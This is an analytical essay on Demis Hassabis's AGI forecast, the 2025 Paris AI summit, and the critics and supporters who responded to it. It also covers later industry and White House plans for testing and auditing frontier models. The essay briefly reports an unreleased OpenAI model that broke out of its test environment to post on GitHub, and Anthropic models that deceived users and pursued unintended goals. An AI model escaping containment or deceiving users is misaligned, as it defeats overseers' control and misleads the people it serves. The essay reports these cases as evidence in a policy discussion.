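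The federal version then stalled. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an executive order, but that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Meanwhile, the federal government was working on its own framework for evaluating models, which it showed to several large companies in August but would not publish. Nolan (2026) reported complaints that this secrecy could give some companies a head start.

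On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the authority would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors qualify. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. By early December they had not launched it.

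Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he says nobody disputes the need for guardrails and the disagreement is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whom they protect. This objection has more force against the companies' version than against the July plan, which included federal supervision to counter its funders' influence.

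The White House took a different approach. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee oversees the process. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

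| | Hassabis's plan | The companies' planned authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | One shared body, with federal help | Undecided | Each company and the auditor it hires |
| Government's part | Oversight | None | Agrees goals and dates with the companies |
| Force | Voluntary, later a condition of deployment in the US | Enforcement powers unspecified | Voluntary |
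| Who is covered | Any developer of frontier-class models | Mainly its three founders at first | Six American companies |
| Early December 2026 | Not set up | Not launched | In force, first deadlines on 31 December |

The accord lacks the most useful part of the July plan, a common set of tests that would let outsiders compare different companies' models. It also has no international element. But it is stronger in one respect, because it also covers training, while the body Hassabis proposed would examine a model shortly before release. In July OpenAI had described an unreleased model that spent an hour breaking out of its test environment to post a result on the website GitHub. A review 30 days before release could have come too late to prevent that.

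On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates. By the end of the month each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will probably also have to choose auditors before any authority exists to certify them.

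Hassabis's call for international standards has gained supporters but has not led to a new institution. On 22 September the EU and 21 governments jointly called for international supervision of frontier AI, and the next day Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. Earlier that month, Amodei had appealed for slower development, and Hassabis had backed the appeal.

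In October 2026 Hassabis said that the wrong regulation would be worse than none. This is consistent with what he asked for in Paris, since he never wanted just any rules, and with the July plan, in which the tests must be shown to work before they become compulsory. But the emphasis is different. In Paris he feared that countries would agree on nothing while the race went on, and by that argument even a clumsy common rule might be better than none if it restrained everyone. The October remark also gives no way to tell a wrong rule from one that a company merely dislikes, so Zuckerberg and Huang could have said the same thing about his standards body.

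## How others responded to the forecast and the summit

Few people replied to Hassabis directly. Those who mentioned his forecast in February 2025 mostly used it as evidence against the summit, without examining his reasons. Transformer's *Leaked* did this before he spoke in Paris. It published a draft of the Paris statement the week before the summit and contrasted the text with his January estimate that AGI was three to five years away.

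After the summit, Hassabis posted that the discussions had been "really useful" and that such events were critical for bringing governments, industry, academics and civil society together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that Hassabis was "very politely screaming that the house is on fire", and told readers to notice what he had left out. Mowshowitz may be reading too much into a courtesy, but his interpretation fits what Hassabis told reporters the same week about the lack of cooperation.

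### Critics who wanted more urgency

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, was surprised at how little the officials in Paris seemed to expect from the next few years. He cited Hassabis's five-year forecast and noted that Amodei and Altman expected AGI sooner. Yet the officials he heard were discussing rules for AI systems already several years old. Roose wanted them to ask what would happen to office workers if AI agents could do millions of their jobs, and what rules would suit a system that could improve itself or attack computer networks unaided. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Wildeford quotes Roose's image of "policymakers on horseback, struggling to install seatbelts on a passing Lamborghini" and agrees with it.

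His case holds even if the forecast is wrong. In the 15 months between the Bletchley Park and Paris summits, governments produced mostly voluntary promises and a few small testing institutes. If AGI has even a modest chance of arriving within five years, a government that waits until it is sure will have no time left to hire testers or plan for lost jobs. Starting early and being wrong would waste some money, but that is a much smaller mistake.

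Transformer made the same complaint more angrily and wanted binding agreements between countries. On the Sunday of his forecast, Hassabis had also said that economists, philosophers and social scientists should spend more time on what people want a world with AGI to be like. Transformer found no such discussion at the summit. It also warned that the first AGI systems were "perhaps two years" away, which was closer to Amodei's date than to Hassabis's. That was a risky way to argue for urgency, because if February 2027 passes without AGI, sceptics will say the whole warning was wrong.

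Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote the commentary for RUSI, was more careful. He cited Hassabis's even odds for 2030 and said nobody had to treat the executives' claims as a proven roadmap, but it would be reckless to ignore the possibility that they would succeed. His evidence was that models had passed difficult tests in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in the previous three months, and that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into American data centres. The test results are better evidence than the spending, because investors can all make the same mistake.

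Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed separate talks among technical and security experts about only the most advanced models, rather than bringing safety back into the main summits, where it would compete with jobs, inclusion and growth. He thought the American government could accept such talks more easily than rules for the whole economy. He was probably right, given that its interest in testing models revived in 2026 largely because of security concerns.

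Bengio criticized the summit without relying on the executives' dates. According to Axios, he wrote on X that science showed major risks on a time horizon that leaders should take much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity." His 298-page *International AI Safety Report* had concluded that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. That range is a sounder basis for planning than any one person's forecast, because a government only has to accept that nobody can rule out extremely rapid progress.

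The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, went furthest. According to CSIS, it called on countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was extremely vague and lacked ambition. The best argument for this advice is that an empty declaration can be worse than none if it lets governments say they have dealt with the matter. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying afterwards that the text's weakness "led countries not to sign". His account matches Britain's public explanation but not the American one, since the Americans had reportedly wanted fewer mentions of catastrophic risk.

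Others read the statement the same way and were pleased. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) regretted that the United States and Britain refused to sign, because their signatures could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks". In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green at Oxford also welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats.

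### Amodei and Altman expected AGI sooner

Amodei thought Hassabis's forecast was too cautious. In a statement Anthropic published on the summit, he wrote that "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The two men differed more than their dates suggest. If "almost certainly" means 95%, Amodei put the chance of a date after 2030 at 5%, compared with Hassabis's 50%.

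Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and named three subjects for the next one. He wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly by controlling the supply of chips. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety plans, and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and AI systems acting on their own. He also wanted governments to track the effects on jobs and eventually to share the gains. He cited Anthropic's own research as a reason for concern, since its models had deceived users and pursued unintended goals even after seemingly harmless training.

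Altman was vaguer about timing. In a blog post on 9 February, the day of Hassabis's forecast, he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view and that the cost of using AI was falling tenfold every year, according to Editorji's *Sam Altman predicts AI cost will drop 10x yearly* (2025). In Paris he gave no date and said AGI "means something different to everybody", according to Business Today's *Paris AI Summit* (2025). He also said that one OpenAI model could already perform a "low single-digit percentage" of all economic tasks, and that anyone who projected the past two years forward would see an "incredible trajectory".

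Altman was more definite in private. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a New York Times report that Altman had told Trump that AGI would arrive during his presidency, which ends in January 2029, only about a year before Hassabis's date. Extending a trend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models are likely to manage the easy tasks first.

### Researchers who doubted the forecast

Many academics thought all three executives were wrong. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* describes a conference of researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February, just before Hassabis spoke. There, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said that training on text alone would never produce human intelligence, "despite what people with financial interests claim". Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Society said large language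 models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, were "far from AGI" because they lacked understanding and any notion of truth. Michael Jordan, a statistician at Berkeley, called the race to build the largest LLM a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream".

LeCun supported his claim with a calculation. He estimated that a person's optic nerves carry about two million bytes of data a second. At that rate, a child who is awake for 11 hours a day would take in roughly 115 trillion bytes by the age of four. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, holds 60 trillion bytes. So a small child has seen more data than a large model has read, and has learned from it how objects move and what happens when you push them.

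The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and people born blind reach normal intelligence without visual input. LeCun's better argument was about what the models could not do. In a passage that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he said AI needed memory, reasoning, planning and models of how the world works. Hassabis had given Kantrowitz a similar list two weeks earlier, but he expected one or two breakthroughs to fill the gaps within years, whereas LeCun told researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs.

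LeCun had wide support for his view that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held this view. Hassabis could have agreed with them, since the question was about the method and not the date. The result counts against the view that scale is enough, but has little bearing on the Paris forecast.

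### What executives gain from early dates

Doubters also questioned whether to trust a forecast from someone who sells the product. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought even their warnings helped them, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for others to handle makes the public dependent on it. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, thought the "false urgency" of an arms race was putting a narrow industry ahead of the public interest. On this view, a forecast that AGI is near attracts investors and then persuades governments to supply electricity and avoid regulation.

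Ó hÉigeartaigh offered Barfield a kinder explanation. People who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies that use them, so executives can sincerely believe their own forecasts. Their sincerity does not make the forecasts reliable, because a group that formed around a belief will tend to hold it whether or not it is true.

Roose replied to the doubters that the discussions in Paris lacked urgency even if one discounted the executives' predictions. Someone who halves Hassabis's odds because of his position still gets a one in four chance of AGI by about 2030, and governments plan for pandemics that are less likely than that. The charge of salesmanship also doesn't fit Hassabis's record well, since he gave a later date than his competitors and moved it even later during 2025.

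The charge of self-interest also applies to the sceptics. HEC Paris pointed out that LeCun emphasised learning from vision while working for a company that was betting on AI glasses. He has since founded a company to build an alternative to language models, so he now stands to gain financially if they fail. Such interests are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they are not evidence that it is wrong.

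### What evidence would settle the disagreements

The most useful evidence about when AGI will arrive would come from outside mathematics and programming, because LeCun already accepts that models do well in those fields. In *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs*, Iakovou reports him saying that they excel wherever reasoning takes the form of a sequence of symbols. More success of that kind would therefore not refute him, though his concession makes his Paris claim that AI still needed "systems that can reason" look dated. He should change his mind if a system built around a language model learned unfamiliar physical jobs about as quickly as a teenager does. Amodei and Hassabis should change theirs if models keep improving at symbolic reasoning for several more years but still cannot learn on the job.

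An early date for AGI makes both common safety rules and moving faster than rivals more pressing, so it does not settle which should come first. Vance and Macron argued for speed without mentioning AGI. According to thezvi's summary of his blog post, Altman argued for pressing on because authoritarian states would otherwise win. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a race between the leading countries was the most direct route to losing control of AGI. Amodei wanted both a lead over rivals and common safety rules, as did Wildeford. Wildeford was glad to see France attract investment because he would rather have data centres there than in China, but he also wanted tests and plans for dangerous models.

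Supporters of speed should reconsider if the leading companies' haste causes a serious accident, or if China accepts limits that outsiders can verify. Supporters of common rules should also reconsider if a rival ignores the rules and uses the delay to overtake those who follow them. There is some evidence for the worry about accidents, such as the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026. There is hardly any evidence on whether China would keep an agreement, because nobody has tried one.

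How far to rely on an uncertain forecast depends partly on which policies are at stake. MacCarthy dismissed fears of extinction, yet he wanted public institutes to test whether new models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Wildeford, who took the short forecasts seriously, asked for similar testing. Such tests are worth doing even if AGI is decades away.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A ban could stop useful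 research too, so it needs much stronger evidence that the danger is close. Doubters should be more willing to consider a ban if people with no financial interest in AI make forecasts similar to Hassabis's, and supporters should be less willing if successive models stop getting better at dangerous tasks.

### Davos and after

In Paris, commentators grouped Hassabis with Altman and Amodei as people who thought AGI was near. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, grouped him with LeCun, because Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. But Hassabis still gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, while LeCun said language models would never reach it.

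LeCun had left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which aims to learn models of the physical world from video. He complained that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled" and said he could not imagine agentic systems that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. By then agents were already writing code for some of Amodei's engineers, so either such systems can predict consequences well enough in software or they don't need to. His claim that household robots and fully self-driving cars still did not exist was better supported. He was still as critical in the summer, when he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for data from video and industrial sensors, as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

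Amodei said at Davos that AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and reach the level of Nobel-winning research in several fields within two. The second date, January 2028, is almost exactly the end of the range he had given in Paris. Altman was not at Davos, but according to Kahn he had said that AI was already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. LeCun said, in remarks reported by heise online's *Meta's head of AI*, that people who say AGI is close are not lying but are either wrong or have a very personal idea of what it means.

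Hassabis disappointed some of the people who had used his forecast to demand faster action. In October 2026 he warned about wrong regulation, by which he meant rushing to legislate before people properly understood the technology, according to 澎湃新闻. Roose and Wildeford had argued that a short forecast left governments no time to wait. Hassabis's forecast was now even shorter, but he was asking legislators to wait until they understood AI better. By his own dates, they might have only two years to do that.
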